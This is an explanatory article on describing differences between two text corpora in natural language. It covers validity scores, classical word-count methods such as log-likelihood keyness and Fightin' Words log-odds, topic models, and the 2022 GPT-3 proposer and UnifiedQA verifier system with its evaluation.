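# Describing differences between text distributions in natural language with language models

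## What it means to describe a difference between two bodies of text

Describing differences between text distributions means stating in ordinary language how one collection of texts differs from another. Each collection is treated as a sample from a wider source, called a distribution, such as all the reviews that an airline's passengers might write. Since 2022, researchers have built systems that use language models for this task. The model reads some texts from both collections, generates a sentence describing a difference, and checks it against many more texts.

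Suppose a manager at Air Canada wants to know what passengers dislike about the company's low-price subsidiary. She has reviews of both airlines and wants to find what the subsidiary's passengers bring up that the others do not. Zhong, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Goal Driven Discovery of Distributional Differences via Language Descriptions*, ran a language-model system on this comparison. It returned the description "mentions lack of legroom", meaning that the subsidiary's reviews contain this complaint more often. The description is short, and the manager can act on it and check it by opening a few reviews.

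### Predicates and validity

The subsidiary's reviews form one corpus, or collection of texts, labeled A, and the parent airline's reviews form another, labeled B. Together they are a corpus pair. The phrase "mentions lack of legroom" is a predicate, meaning that it is true or false of any single review. A corpus can be far too long to give to a model (those that Zhong and colleagues gathered hold about 17,000 texts on average), so the work is split into two steps. First, a language model called the proposer reads a small random sample from each side and suggests predicates. Then a verifier, usually another model, checks whether each predicate holds for each of a large number of individual texts. *Describing Differences between Text Distributions with Natural Language* (Zhong, Snell and colleagues, 2022) introduced this arrangement. The 2023 system added a statement of the user's goal and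 a final test on held-out texts, which are not shown to the proposer.

The verifier's answers add up to a number called validity. Write T(h, x) for the certainty, from 0 to 1, that predicate h is true of text x. Then

$$V(h) = \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{x \in A} T(h,x) \;-\; \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{x \in B} T(h,x)$$

If a predicate is true of 40% of A and 25% of B, its validity is 0.40 − 0.25 = 0.15. A validity of 0 means the predicate is equally common in both, and a negative validity means it is more common in B.

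The formula does not specify whose certainty T measures, and a validity score is hard to interpret without knowing this. Zhong and colleagues asked three crowd workers to rate each text on a scale from "Certainly Yes" (1) to "Certainly No" (0) and averaged the ratings. Because this is expensive, a language model replaces the workers inside the system. For the legroom predicate, the workers' ratings gave a validity of 0.16 and the model's gave 0.38. The model's ratings also gave the higher validity for all thirteen findings that passed the paper's significance test. Selection may explain part of that gap, since the model scored the half of the data that the proposer had searched and the workers scored the other half.

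Validity also loses information. A predicate true of 15% of A and none of B scores 0.15, and so does one true of 95% of A and 80% of B. The first is rare but identifies a text as coming from A whenever it holds, while the second is true of most texts in both. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues object to a single score for this reason in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026), which compares the answers that two language models give to the same prompts. They report how often a described behaviour appears and, separately, how often it identifies the right model when it does.

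### Detecting, sorting and describing

Describing in words how two corpora differ is easy to confuse with detecting that they differ or identifying which corpus a text came from. Tools that are good at those two tasks may not help at all with the description.

Statistical tests and distance scores can detect a difference between two collections of text. *A Two-Sample Test of Text Generation Similarity* (2025) estimates the entropy of each document, roughly how much information it carries, and tests whether the average entropy is the same for both sources. *Fidelity-Diversity Metrics for Text* (2026) gives two scores, one for how far the texts of one collection lie from the region the other occupies, and one for how differently the two collections are spread over that region. With either method, a manager comparing two sets of reviews would learn that they differ, and perhaps by how much,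 but not that the difference is about legroom.

A classifier can sort two groups of text very accurately without showing what it bases its decisions on. Zhong and colleagues (2022) trained one on a well-known collection of spam and ordinary text messages, and it reached 99% accuracy on messages of the same kind. Given the same two groups, their system for describing differences returned the sentence that spam "has a higher number of hyperlinks". This led them to test the classifier on ten of their own messages about research, all of which contained web links. It labelled all ten as spam, but none of them after the links were deleted.

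A true description can be a poor classifier. For example, if the two corpora are the same size and a predicate holds for 40% of A and 25% of B, guessing "A" when it is true and "B" when it is false is right 57.5% of the time, slightly better than chance. This doesn't matter to the manager, who already knows which airline each review is about. But many systems rank candidate descriptions by how well they separate the two corpora, which favours the descriptions that separate best even if they don't tell users what they want to know.

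### Statements about a whole collection

A verifier that reads one text at a time can only check claims that make sense for one text. Zhong and colleagues ran into this in 2023 when they compared popular dictionary entries with less popular ones and the proposer described the popular ones as "more likely to include slang". A single entry either includes slang or doesn't, so they had a language model shorten the description to "includes slang" and then compared how often that was true of each group. Their 2022 system instead handled comparatives by drawing one text from each group and asking, for example, which was longer.

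Neither repair works for "A is more varied". In *Beyond One Output*, Reif, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked a language model many times for a short biography of an invented historical figure, and most of the figures were named Elara. Each biography is fine by itself, but the sameness exists only across the set, so T(h, x) has no value for any x. Drawing pairs does not help much either, because one text from A and one from B don't show how much A's texts resemble each other. A proposer could offer "is about someone named Elara", which would get a high validity. But if the model had rotated through five stock names, covering them would take five predicates, and none of the five would describe the lack of variety.

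Variety in text is also hard to define. Reif and colleagues interviewed thirteen researchers, who talked freely about the spread and the outliers of a model's outputs but had no common way to measure either. One asked whether stories with different plots count as similar if they are all about a boy named Joe and a dog named Fido. In three crowdsourced studies that followed, with 47, 44 and 40 participants, people were more accurate at judging which of two sets of outputs was more diverse when they used a graph that merged the outputs into one picture, and more accurate at finding specific differences when they used a plain list. Checking predicates one text at a time, as the verifier does, is like reading the list, and it will tend to miss variety and outliers unless they are measured separately.

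### Precision and recall

Systems usually return several descriptions for one corpus pair, and two numbers grade the set. Precision is the share of the reported descriptions that state real differences. Recall is the share of the real differences that the system reports. (Work on text generation sometimes uses the same two words for the overlap between two distributions, which is a different quantity.)

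Counting findings requires rules because systems can report the same difference more than once. On airline reviews, the 2023 system returned "mentions the staff being rude and unhelpful" and, as a separate finding, a paraphrase that called the staff's attitude rude and unprofessional. *Searching for What Matters* (2026), a study of discovery in large data tables, sets out rules that also apply to text. It merges duplicates before counting. A valid finding counts towards precision even if it is missing from the experimenters' list, and several reports of one listed difference count once towards recall. Suppose a system reports ten descriptions, two of which paraphrase others. If six of the remaining eight are valid, precision is 6/8 = 0.75. If four of those six match different entries on a list of ten known differences, recall is 4/10 = 0.40.

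Measuring recall requires a complete list of the real differences between the two corpora, which nobody has for naturally occurring texts. Experimenters get around this by building the corpora themselves with known differences. Otherwise, they can only grade the descriptions a method returns. Kempf and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their own evaluation.

Precision depends on what counts as a "real" difference. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) accepts a difference as valid if a judge model finds the property more often in one dataset by a margin above 1%. A predicate true of 27% of A and 25% of B would pass, though few readers would consider it a discovery. Precision figures from two papers are therefore comparable only if both use the same threshold.

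### Four ways a true description can disappoint

Some descriptions are false, and their validity on held-out texts is zero or negative. Others are more troublesome because they have positive validity but are still of little use.

A true description is irrelevant if it does not answer the user's question. Zhong and colleagues imagine a student who compares convincing essays with unconvincing ones to learn about writing style. "Writes in first person" is a relevant answer. "Argues for abortion" may be just as true of the convincing essays, but it does not describe style, though it would be relevant to a student of political topics. Relevance therefore depends on the user, and even people who share a rubric disagree about it. When three of the researchers rated 400 proposed predicates for relevance, their agreement had a kappa of 0.56, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

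A vague description, such as Kempf and colleagues' example "Model A produces better responses", gives the reader nothing definite to look for. Its validity can still be high, because a verifier may well answer it consistently. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments with planted differences, in which validated descriptions that failed to name the planted trait separated the two models' answers almost as well as those that named it. Wording can also be too precise. "Uses '|' more often" leaves the reader to work out that the model has started drawing tables.

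A trivial description restates how the corpora were collected. If A is news from 2008 and B is news from 2007, then "contains news from 2008" has near-perfect validity, but the user already knew it. A useful description can also contain a trivial part. When comparing reviews of American Airlines with reviews of Delta, the proposer wrote "mentions American Airlines' staff being unfriendly and unhelpful". Hardly any review of Delta could satisfy that, however rude Delta's staff were, so the airline's name inflates the score. Without the name, the predicate would test what the user cares about. Zhong and colleagues treat such cases as a kind of irrelevance, but trivial descriptions are worth separating from other irrelevant ones because one can identify them from the collection procedure, without knowing what the user wanted.

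A spurious description states a difference that exists between the samples but comes from something other than the contrast under study. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (Xu, Liu and Ai, 2026) gives an example from earlier work on political language, in which mentions of national parks predict a speaker's party because public land is spread unevenly across the American states. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose 30% of speeches from states with much public land mention parks, compared with 5% of speeches from other states, regardless of party. If 60% of party A's speeches and 20% of party B's come from states with much public land, the overall rates are 20% and 10%, so validity is 0.10, even though it is zero within either group of states. Testing on held-out speeches does not reveal the problem, because they have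 the same imbalance, so a researcher has to suspect geography and compare speeches from similar states.

### Who asks for such descriptions

Spurious differences are probably the most harmful kind for social scientists, who want to draw conclusions about parties or teachers, not about the accidents of a sample. Xu and colleagues work with congressional language and transcripts of mathematics lessons. Neuroscientists have used the same tools. *Divergences between Language Models and Human Brains* (2023) uses a proposer and a verifier to find what distinguishes the sentences on which a language model's predictions diverge from recorded brain responses.

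People who build or inherit datasets have nearly the opposite need, because they may lack a description of how the data came about. Several research groups had used a collection called SUBJ to test whether models can tell subjective sentences from objective ones. The 2022 system described the "objective" class as "is a plot summary of a film" and the "subjective" class as "is a quote from a film review". Zhong and colleagues checked the original paper and found that its compilers had taken the sentences from plot summaries and review snippets. People using the dataset could learn from these descriptions what its compilers already knew. *Understanding Autonomous Driving Datasets by Describing Differences between Image Subsets* (2026) extends this use to collections of driving images.

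Others compare language models, treating two models' answers to a fixed set of prompts as A and B. They may want to know, for instance, what else changed when a developer retrained a model. Researchers who study preference data, which records which of two answers a person liked better, do similar work. *VibeCheck* (Dunlap, Mandal, et al., 2024) described the traits that separate the answers of Meta's Llama-3-70b from those of OpenAI's GPT-4. These traits predicted which model had written an answer with 80% accuracy and which answer people preferred with 61% accuracy. The second figure matters most to someone choosing between the models. A trait like frequent use of the letter "e", the paper's own example, could raise the first figure without changing the second.

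## Before language models: comparing corpora by counting words

Long before language models, linguists and political scientists compared corpora mostly by counting words. If the passengers in corpus A complain about refunds more than those in B, the word "refund" should appear more often in A. It is hard to tell which differences are meaningful, because chance alone produces large differences in counts for very common words such as "the" and large ratios for very rare ones. The classical methods differ mainly in how they deal with this problem.

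### The log-likelihood test

Corpus linguists score each word by how surprising the gap is between its counts in the two corpora, and they call this score keyness. The usual measure is a log-likelihood ratio, which *Accurate Methods for the Statistics of Surprise and Coincidence* (Dunning, 1993) recommended for text. Dunning treated a text as a series of coin flips, one per word, each of which either produces the word of interest or doesn't.

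Suppose the word occurs $k_1$ times among the $n_1$ words of A and $k_2$ times among the $n_2$ words of B. The test compares two explanations. Either the word has one rate in both corpora, $p = (k_1+k_2)/(n_1+n_2)$, or each corpus has its own rate, $p_1 = k_1/n_1$ and $p_2 = k_2/n_2$. The likelihood of a rate $p$, given $k$ occurrences in $n$ words, is $L(p;k,n) = p^k(1-p)^{n-k}$. The statistic measures how much better the separate rates fit:

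$$-2\log\lambda = 2\left[\log L(p_1;k_1,n_1) + \log L(p_2;k_2,n_2) - \log L(p;k_1,n_1) - \log L(p;k_2,n_2)\right]$$

UCREL's *Log-likelihood and effect size calculator*, an online tool from Lancaster University, uses a shorter form with a different derivation. If $a$ and $b$ are the two counts, and $E_A$ and $E_B$ are the counts one would expect if the word had the same rate in both corpora, then

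$$G^2 = 2\left(a \ln\frac{a}{E_A} + b \ln\frac{b}{E_B}\right)$$

Say "refund" occurs 60 times in 100,000 words of A and 30 times in 100,000 words of B. The corpora are the same size, so the expected count is 45 in each, and

$$G^2 = 2\left(60 \ln\frac{60}{45} + 30 \ln\frac{30}{45}\right) = 2(17.26 - 12.16) \approx 10.2$$

Dunning's longer formula gives a value within 0.01 of this. A score above 3.8 is significant at the 5% level and one above 6.6 at the 1% level, so "refund" passes easily. The analyst repeats the calculation for every word in A and, as Rayson and Potts describe, sorts the words by score. A sign on each score shows whether A overuses or underuses the word.

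Dunning wanted to replace the chi-squared test and similar methods, which approximate the distribution of word counts with a bell curve. The approximation works for frequent words but fails badly for rare ones, making a single appearance look nearly impossible. If a word is expected 0.01 times in 100 words of text, the exact chance of seeing it at least once is 0.0099, but the bell curve gives about 3 in 10²³. This matters because words with a frequency below one in 50,000 make up 20–30% of ordinary news-wire text.

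He showed the effect on 31,777 words of text from the Union Bank of Switzerland, looking for pairs of neighbouring words that occurred together more often than their separate frequencies would predict. Almost all the pairs that chi-squared ranked highest occurred only once, including one with a misspelling, "sees posibilities". The log-likelihood ratio ranked "the swiss", "can be" and "previous year" highest.

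A high $G^2$ makes chance an unlikely explanation, but it does not measure the size of the difference. If both corpora were ten times longer and the rates stayed the same, $G^2$ for "refund" would rise tenfold to 102. Some analysts therefore use the log ratio, the base-2 logarithm of the rate in A divided by the rate in B, which is 1 for "refund" at either size. However, *Assessing keyness using permutation tests* (Mildenberger, 2023) points out that the log ratio tends to give very high scores to rare words whose counts may differ by chance. A word that occurs four times in A and once in B has a log ratio of 2, twice that of "refund", but a $G^2$ of only 1.9.

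### When one text supplies most of the count

The coin-flip model assumes that a word's probability never changes and that each word is independent of its neighbours. Dunning acknowledged that neither assumption is strictly true of text. Someone who writes "refund" is likely to use the word again in the next sentence, so its occurrences cluster.

Suppose A and B each contain 500 reviews averaging 200 words. One customer pasted the airline's 2,000-word refund policy into a review in A, and the policy contains 45 of A's 60 occurrences of the word. Another 15 reviews in A and 30 reviews in B use the word once each. $G^2$ is still 10.2 because the formula uses only the totals. Without the pasted policy, A has 15 occurrences in 98,000 words, and $G^2$ is 4.8. That is also significant at the 5% level, but now B overuses the word.

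The same problem occurs on a larger scale in real corpora. According to *Analyzing Word Frequencies in Large Text Corpora Using Inter-Arrival Times and Bootstrapping*, the coin-flip model flags large numbers of words as unexpectedly frequent. One of the paper's two proposed replacements accounts for how a word's occurrences are spread out. Koplenig (2019), in *A non-parametric significance test to compare corpora*, goes further and rejects the classical tests for corpus work because corpora don't meet their assumption of randomness.

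The simplest fix is to treat each text, instead of each word, as one observation. Paquot and Bestgen discuss the Wilcoxon-Mann-Whitney test, which ranks all the texts by how often the word appears in them and checks whether A's texts tend to rank higher than B's. The pasted policy would then be one high-ranking text among 500. Paquot and Bestgen note that such tests had not caught on among corpus linguists.

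The analyst can also run a permutation test by pooling the reviews, splitting them at random into two groups of the original sizes, and recalculating the gap. Repeating this thousands of times shows how often chance produces a gap as large as the real one. In the refund example, every split puts the pasted policy, with its 45 occurrences, in one group or the other. Nearly every split would therefore produce a gap of at least 30, so the real gap of 30 would not look unusual.

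The validity score used by later language-model systems also counts texts. The predicate "mentions a refund" is true of 16 of A's 500 reviews and 30 of B's, so its validity is 0.032 − 0.060 = −0.028, which correctly indicates that it is more common in B. Validity would still be misleading if one passenger had posted twenty separate reviews.

### Log-odds with an informative prior

Political scientists ran into the problem of common and rare words when they studied how parties frame an issue. *Fightin' Words* (Monroe, Colaresi and Quinn, 2008) compared what Democratic and Republican senators said about abortion in 1999 and 2000. It counted word stems, so "babi" covers both "baby" and "babies". Subtracting one party's rates from the other's produced lists dominated by "to" for the Democrats and "the" for the Republicans. Odds ratios gave too much weight to obscure words instead. The odds of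 a Republican using "babi", an informative stem, were 5.4 times those of a Democrat, but the ratio for "April" was even higher, at 7.4.

A common fix is to delete function words such as "the" and "of" before counting. Monroe and colleagues objected that this would also delete "her", which plainly has political content in a debate about abortion. Their own method keeps every word and adds imaginary occurrences to both corpora before comparing them. For a word $w$ with counts $a_w$ and $b_w$ in A and B, the difference in log-odds is

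$$\delta_w = \ln\frac{a_w+\alpha_w}{n_A+\alpha_0-a_w-\alpha_w} - \ln\frac{b_w+\alpha_w}{n_B+\alpha_0-b_w-\alpha_w}$$

Here $\alpha_w$ is the number of imaginary occurrences of $w$, and $\alpha_0$ is the total over all words. In statistical terms the $\alpha$ values form a Dirichlet prior, a statement of what one expects before seeing the data. The prior is "informative" when $\alpha_w$ is proportional to the word's frequency in a larger background collection, in this case Senate speeches on all topics. The last step divides by the standard deviation to give a z-score:

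$$z_w = \frac{\delta_w}{\sqrt{\dfrac{1}{a_w+\alpha_w}+\dfrac{1}{b_w+\alpha_w}}}$$

The invented counts below show what each step does. The two corpora and the background each contain 100,000 words, and the prior uses the background counts without scaling.

| Word | Count in A | Count in B | Count in background | $\delta$ without prior | z without prior | $\delta$ with prior | z with prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
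| the | 6,300 | 5,900 | 6,000 | 0.07 | 3.9 | 0.04 | 2.7 |
| refund | 60 | 30 | 5 | 0.69 | 3.1 | 0.62 | 3.0 |
| monsoon | 4 | 0 | 1 | infinite | undefined | 1.61 | 1.5 |

Without a prior, "monsoon" has infinite log-odds because B never uses it. The prior makes its score finite, but its $\delta$ of 1.61 is still the highest in the table. Dividing by the standard deviation moves it to the bottom, since four occurrences are weak evidence. "The" is so frequent that a 7% difference in its rate gives it the highest z-score without the prior. The prior adds 6,000 occurrences of "the" to each corpus, which dilutes the difference, but only five of "refund". A word therefore keeps its score if it is much more common in the two corpora than in the background.

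The Senate speeches followed the same pattern. When Monroe and colleagues used the informative prior, the stems of "alive", "infant", "brutal", "brain" and "necessary" replaced "the", "you", "not", "of" and "be" in the Republican top twenty.

The size of the prior is a matter of judgement. They chose the equivalent of 500 words per party per day, which hardly changed the results for heavily debated topics, such as defence after the invasion of Iraq, but dominated them for topics with little speech. The method also shares a weakness with the keyness test. Its variance formula uses only total counts, so the pasted refund policy would mislead it too. Finally, it scores every word in the vocabulary, with no obvious cutoff for which words to read.

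### Classifiers that keep only a few words

A sparse classifier produces a shorter list. It learns to predict which corpus a text came from, and a penalty forces it to use few words. In the most common version, logistic regression with an L1 penalty, the computer chooses an intercept $\beta_0$ and a weight $\beta_w$ for each word or phrase so as to minimise

$$\sum_i \ln\left(1+e^{-s_i(\beta_0+\sum_w \beta_w x_{iw})}\right) + c\sum_w |\beta_w|$$

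where $x_{iw}$ is the count of word $w$ in text $i$, and $s_i$ is +1 for a text from A and −1 for a text from B. The first sum measures prediction errors. The second charges a fixed price $c$ per unit of weight, however small the weight is, so a word that does not reduce the errors enough to pay for itself gets a weight of exactly zero. The output is the handful of words with non-zero weights.

A word that the classifier drops may still be more common in one corpus than in the other. If "refund" and "reimbursement" tend to appear in the same reviews, the classifier may keep only one of them, because adding the other would do little to improve its predictions.

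Monroe and colleagues' more basic objection was that a classifier predicts party from words, whereas a senator's party influences her words, not the other way round, and the analyst already knows her party. They preferred to model word use given party, with the same kind of penalty, so that most words show a difference of exactly zero. On abortion, this left "kill", "babi", "procedur", "child", "mother" and "abort" as the main Republican stems, and "women", "woman", "decis", "famili", "friend" and "right" as the main Democratic ones.

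They also tried the model on speeches congratulating home-state sports teams, where they expected no partisan difference. It found only three words, all with very small effects, including "football" on the Republican side. This is a useful check on any method for finding differences, because a method may return a list of differences even when the corpora are alike.

### Topic models

Topic models group words before comparing the corpora. Each topic is a probability distribution over the vocabulary, and each document is a mixture of topics. The probability of word $w$ in document $d$ is

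$$p(w \mid d) = \sum_k \theta_{dk}\,\beta_{kw}$$

where $\theta_{dk}$ is the share of document $d$ that belongs to topic $k$, and $\beta_{kw}$ is the probability of word $w$ within that topic. The computer estimates both from the texts alone. Nobody tells it what the topics are, and people usually read a topic by looking at its most probable words.

The basic model ignores which corpus a document comes from. The structural topic model, which political scientists developed in the 2010s, adds covariates, meaning known facts about each document such as its source, author or date. The expected topic shares then depend on these facts:

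$$\theta_d \sim \text{LogisticNormal}(x_d\gamma, \Sigma)$$

To compare two corpora, $x_d$ can be 1 for texts from A and 0 for texts from B, so that $\gamma$ captures how the topic shares differ between them. The model might estimate, for example, that a topic takes up 12% of A and 7% of B. It can also let the words within a topic vary by group, which matters when both corpora discuss the same subject in different terms. Because $x_d$ can include more than one variable, an analyst can compare parties while holding the speaker's state constant, if the data include it.

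A statement about topic shares is only useful if people can tell what the topic is. Chang, Boyd-Graber and colleagues tested this in *Reading Tea Leaves* (2009) with paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk. They fitted three kinds of topic model, with 50, 100 and 150 topics, to 8,447 New York Times articles and 10,000 Wikipedia articles. In the first task, a worker saw six words in random order. Five were the most probable words of one topic, and the sixth was an intruder that had a low probability in that topic and a high one in another. If the five words belong together, the intruder should be easy to spot. Eight workers judged each set.

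Some topics passed the test easily, such as one with the words "artist", "exhibition", "gallery", "museum" and "painting". Another topic's five most probable words, according to the model, were "committee", "legislation", "proposal", "republican" and "taxis", but seven of the eight workers picked "taxis" as the intruder.

The second task tested whether the model had assigned sensible topics to documents. Workers read the title and opening sentences of an article and chose which of four topics did not belong to it. They mostly agreed with the model on narrow subjects such as the Lindy Hop dance, but disagreed on the article "Book", which covers history, science and commerce.

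The topic models that predicted unseen text best often had the topics that made least sense to people. The correlated topic model, which allows topics to occur together, gave the best predictions in most comparisons. On Wikipedia with 150 topics, its average log-likelihood per word was −7.39, against −7.43 for the standard model (higher is better), but its topics did worst with the human judges. Models with more topics also tended to predict better and to have topics that made less sense.

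Chang and colleagues still considered topics useful for exploring a corpus, because people found many of them coherent. But the word task is easier than an analyst's task. A person can recognise that "taxis" is out of place among political words without naming the topic, and two people who both spot the intruder might name the topic differently.

### From a list of words to a description

All of these methods produce words and numbers, which the analyst still has to turn into a description. Monroe and colleagues concluded from their lists that Republicans framed abortion from the point of view of the baby and Democrats from that of the woman. This is a good natural-language description, but three political scientists who already knew the debate wrote it. Other entries are harder to interpret. The stem "bankruptci" came out as strongly Democratic on some measures because Senator Charles Schumer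 had proposed an amendment to stop protesters at abortion clinics from using bankruptcy to avoid fines, which a reader could not guess from the word alone.

A list of distinctive words can hint at a difference that no single word on it describes. In speeches about taxes, "death" and "penalty" were among the prominent Republican words and "estate" and "wealthiest" among the Democratic ones. A reader who knows American politics will see that "death tax" and "estate tax" are two names for the same tax, but word counts treat "death" and "estate" as unrelated.

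Paraphrase can also hide a difference completely. Suppose passengers demand their money back in 60 reviews in A and 30 in B, using ten different phrases ("credited my card", "want my money back" and so on) equally often. Each phrase then occurs six times in A and three times in B, with a $G^2$ of about 1.0, far below the threshold of 3.8. Together they would score 10.2, but the test treats each phrase separately, so adding phrases to the vocabulary doesn't help. A topic model might group some of the phrases if they share words or tend to appear in the same reviews.

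Tone is even harder to detect by counting words. "They refunded me the same day" and "I'm still waiting for my refund" add to the same topic and to nearly the same word counts, and a sarcastic "lovely four-hour wait" adds to the count for "lovely". For such reasons, Zhong, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Explaining Datasets in Words* that weights over words and phrases do not directly explain abstract concepts. In *What is different between these datasets?*, Babbar, Guo and Rudin (2024) treat single tokens, which are words or pieces of words, as features that people cannot interpret. That seems fair for "to" or "my" but too harsh for "refund".

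Anyone can recompute the word counts and get the same answer, but another reader could look at the same twenty words and write a different sentence from the analyst's. Nobody could tell from the word counts which sentence was true of more speeches. The classical procedure ends once the analyst has written her sentence, without going back to count how many speeches take the baby's point of view.

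## 2022: a proposer and a verifier

In 2022, Zhong and colleagues used language models to write the description and to check it, two steps that the classical methods left out. The proposer was OpenAI's GPT-3, and the verifier was a smaller model. Many later systems use different models and tests but keep this division of work.

### Scoring a description on pairs of texts

The search needed a score to maximise. Let $x_1$ be a text from A, $x_0$ a text from B, and $s$ a description such as "is longer in sentence length". Zhong and colleagues defined

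$$h_s(x_1,x_0)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if people consider } x_1 \text{ more } s \text{ than } x_0\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

where a majority vote of crowd workers settles what people consider. The score is the average of $h_s$ over random pairs, which they called classification accuracy:

$$CA(s)=\mathbb{E}_{x_1\sim A,\;x_0\sim B}\left[h_s(x_1,x_0)\right]$$

Comparing pairs works well for properties that come in degrees. If every text in A had 21 words and every text in B had 20, "is longer" would have a CA of 1, while someone judging whether each text is long, one at a time, would probably find no difference between A and B. But a CA of 1 would not show that the texts differ by only one word.

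Predicates that are simply true or false need a rule for ties. If both reviews in a pair mention legroom, or neither does, then neither is "more" so. Under the strict definition such a pair adds nothing to CA, but the formula that the system used in practice counts it as half. Suppose the predicate is true of a share $p$ of A and a share $q$ of B. Then

$$CA = p(1-q) + \tfrac{1}{2}\left[pq+(1-p)(1-q)\right] = \tfrac{1}{2}(1+p-q) = \frac{1+V}{2}$$

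where $V$ is the validity. For a predicate that is true of 40% of A and 25% of B, the chance that only A's text fits is 0.40 × 0.75 = 0.30, and the chance that only B's fits is 0.60 × 0.25 = 0.15. CA is therefore ½(0.30 − 0.15 + 1) = 0.575, the same 57.5% as for someone who uses the predicate to sort single reviews from two corpora of equal size.

CA and validity thus rank true-or-false predicates in the same order. With ties counted as half, CA is also the AUC, the chance that a score ranks a random text from one corpus above a random text from the other. Validity no longer determines the AUC when ratings can take values between 0 and 1. In their 2023 follow-up, Zhong and colleagues found that the predicate "references violence or aggression" applied more often to song lyrics from the 1980s than to those from the 1970s, with a validity of about 0.06 and an AUC of about 0.58. The formula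 for true-or-false predicates would give an AUC of 0.53. The actual AUC is probably higher because it counts every pair in which the 1980s lyric has the higher rating, even if the ratings are close.

### From two corpora to sixty candidates

GPT-3 could process at most 2,048 tokens at a time, so Zhong and colleagues put only five texts from each corpus into a prompt. The prompt ended with "Compared to group 0, each sentence from group 1", and GPT-3 completed the sentence.

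Five texts from each corpus are often too few to show how the corpora differ. If 40% of A's reviews and 25% of B's mention legroom, then in 43% of prompts with five random reviews from each, A's reviews mention it no more often than B's. To get clearer examples, Zhong and colleagues trained a classifier, RoBERTa-Large, to predict which corpus a text came from, and filled the prompts with the texts it classified most confidently. The classifier didn't explain its predictions, but this didn't matter because it was used only to choose the texts GPT-3 read.

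They sampled texts from the 5% of each corpus that the classifier was most confident about, from the top 20%, and from the whole corpus. At each of these three levels, they drew ten random sets of texts and took two completions per set, for 60 candidates in total. The two stricter levels can make a rare feature look typical, because GPT-3 is given the extremes of each corpus. The third level is ordinary random sampling, so a third of the candidates did not depend on the classifier.

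Zhong and colleagues also had to restrict what GPT-3 could write. A typical completion was "is more positive, while sentences from group 0 are ungrammatical". This makes two claims, so the verifier could not give a single answer if only one were true. The second claim also describes group 0 as a whole, but the verifier receives only individual texts. The researchers therefore blocked words such as "group" and ended the output at the first comma or full stop, which would shorten this example to "is more positive". As a result, the system cannot return a description that needs a second clause.

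### Checking the candidates

The verifier was UnifiedQA, a question-answering model with 11 billion parameters. Its prompt contained one text from each corpus and a question such as "Is it true that sentence A is more positive?" Write $V(s,x_1,x_0)$, which is not the validity $V$, for the model's answer when $x_1$ comes first, with 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no". The score for the pair is

$$\hat{h}_s(x_1,x_0)=\tfrac{1}{2}\left(V(s,x_1,x_0)-V(s,x_0,x_1)+1\right)$$

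Each pair goes through the model twice, once in each order. The score is 1 if the model answers "yes" when A's text comes first and "no" when B's does, 0 if the answers are reversed, and ½ if both answers are the same. Without the second question, a model that tended to answer "yes" would give every description a high score.

The system averaged these scores over 400 random pairs for each candidate, then returned the five candidates with the highest averages. This takes 60 × 400 × 2 = 48,000 questions for one corpus pair if all 60 candidates are different.

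The 2022 system would return five descriptions even if the two corpora were alike. Suppose none of the sixty candidates describes a real difference, and each is true of 40% of both corpora. The estimated CA of each would vary around 0.50 with a standard error of about 0.017. If the errors were independent, the best of the sixty would score about 0.54 by chance, which is the expected score of a predicate with a true validity of 0.08. The system had no significance test to tell these cases apart, but the 2023 version added one.

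Later verifiers mostly stopped comparing texts in pairs. The verifier in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* scores each document separately as 0 or 1, and its prompt includes an instruction to answer "no" when unsure. Scoring documents separately is simpler and needs no rule for ties, but a property like length then requires a cutoff.

### Training data for both models

Neither GPT-3 nor UnifiedQA had been trained for this task, and no existing dataset paired descriptions with texts that fit them and texts that didn't. Zhong and colleagues built one in three stages.

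They wrote ten descriptions, then repeatedly showed GPT-3 five from the pool and added any new ones it produced, until they had 302. These ranged from the shallow (the word "yay" at the end of the sentence) to the political ("supports universal healthcare").

In the second stage, GPT-3 wrote texts to fit each description. Some texts fit only because they repeated the description's words, as in "I love school" for "loves school", so the researchers listed forbidden words for each description by hand. This produced texts such as "My advisor is really helpful and I learned a lot." As examples that did not fit a description, they used texts written for other descriptions. This works for "talks about microwaves", which few random texts satisfy, but not for "uses past tense", which many do. For descriptions like the second, they wrote an opposite, such as "uses future tense", and used its texts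 instead. Adding these opposites brought the pool to 352 descriptions, each with 15 generated texts.

Finally, three crowd workers judged whether each text fitted its description, and the majority decided. Where fewer than five texts remained, the researchers wrote more themselves.

They used the results to fine-tune both models, training them further on examples of the new task. GPT-3 learned to produce a description from five texts that fitted it and five that did not. UnifiedQA learned to pick which of two texts better fitted a description. They then averaged UnifiedQA's new weights with its old ones to improve its performance on texts unlike those in the training data.

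### The test on 54 classification tasks

Zhong and colleagues tested the system on 54 existing datasets that sort texts into two classes, such as questions that ask about a location and questions that don't. People had already written descriptions of the positive class in each dataset, 2.2 on average. With the positive class as A and the other class as B, the system had to recover the human description from the texts.

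They first tried an automatic measure of similarity between sentences, BERTScore. It ranked the systems in the expected order, but the best scored 0.930 and the worst 0.899, and the researchers could not tell what such a small gap meant. So they rated all 1,350 descriptions (five systems, 54 tasks, five descriptions each) by hand, without knowing which system had produced which. The scale had four levels:

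- A: mostly the same meaning as a human description ("is related to sports" for "is about sports")
- B: close but different ("is about sports team" for "is about sports")
- C: highly correlated but different in meaning ("people needs shelter" for "there is an earthquake")
- D: unrelated

Each task counted once, under the best rating that any of the system's five descriptions received. The last two columns below give the share of tasks rated A or B, first using the best of the five descriptions and then using only the one the system ranked first.

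| System | A | B | C | D | A or B, best of five | A or B, top one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 175B, tuned, with verifier | 31 | 10 | 7 | 6 | 76% | 59% |
| GPT-3 13B, tuned, with verifier | 22 | 11 | 10 | 11 | 61% | 44% |
| GPT-3 13B, untuned, with verifier | 11 | 6 | 10 | 27 | 31% | 20% |
| GPT-3 13B, untuned, no verifier | 4 | 0 | 6 | 44 | 7% | 6% |
| Candidates only from the training descriptions, with verifier | 5 | 5 | 21 | 23 | 19% | 13% |

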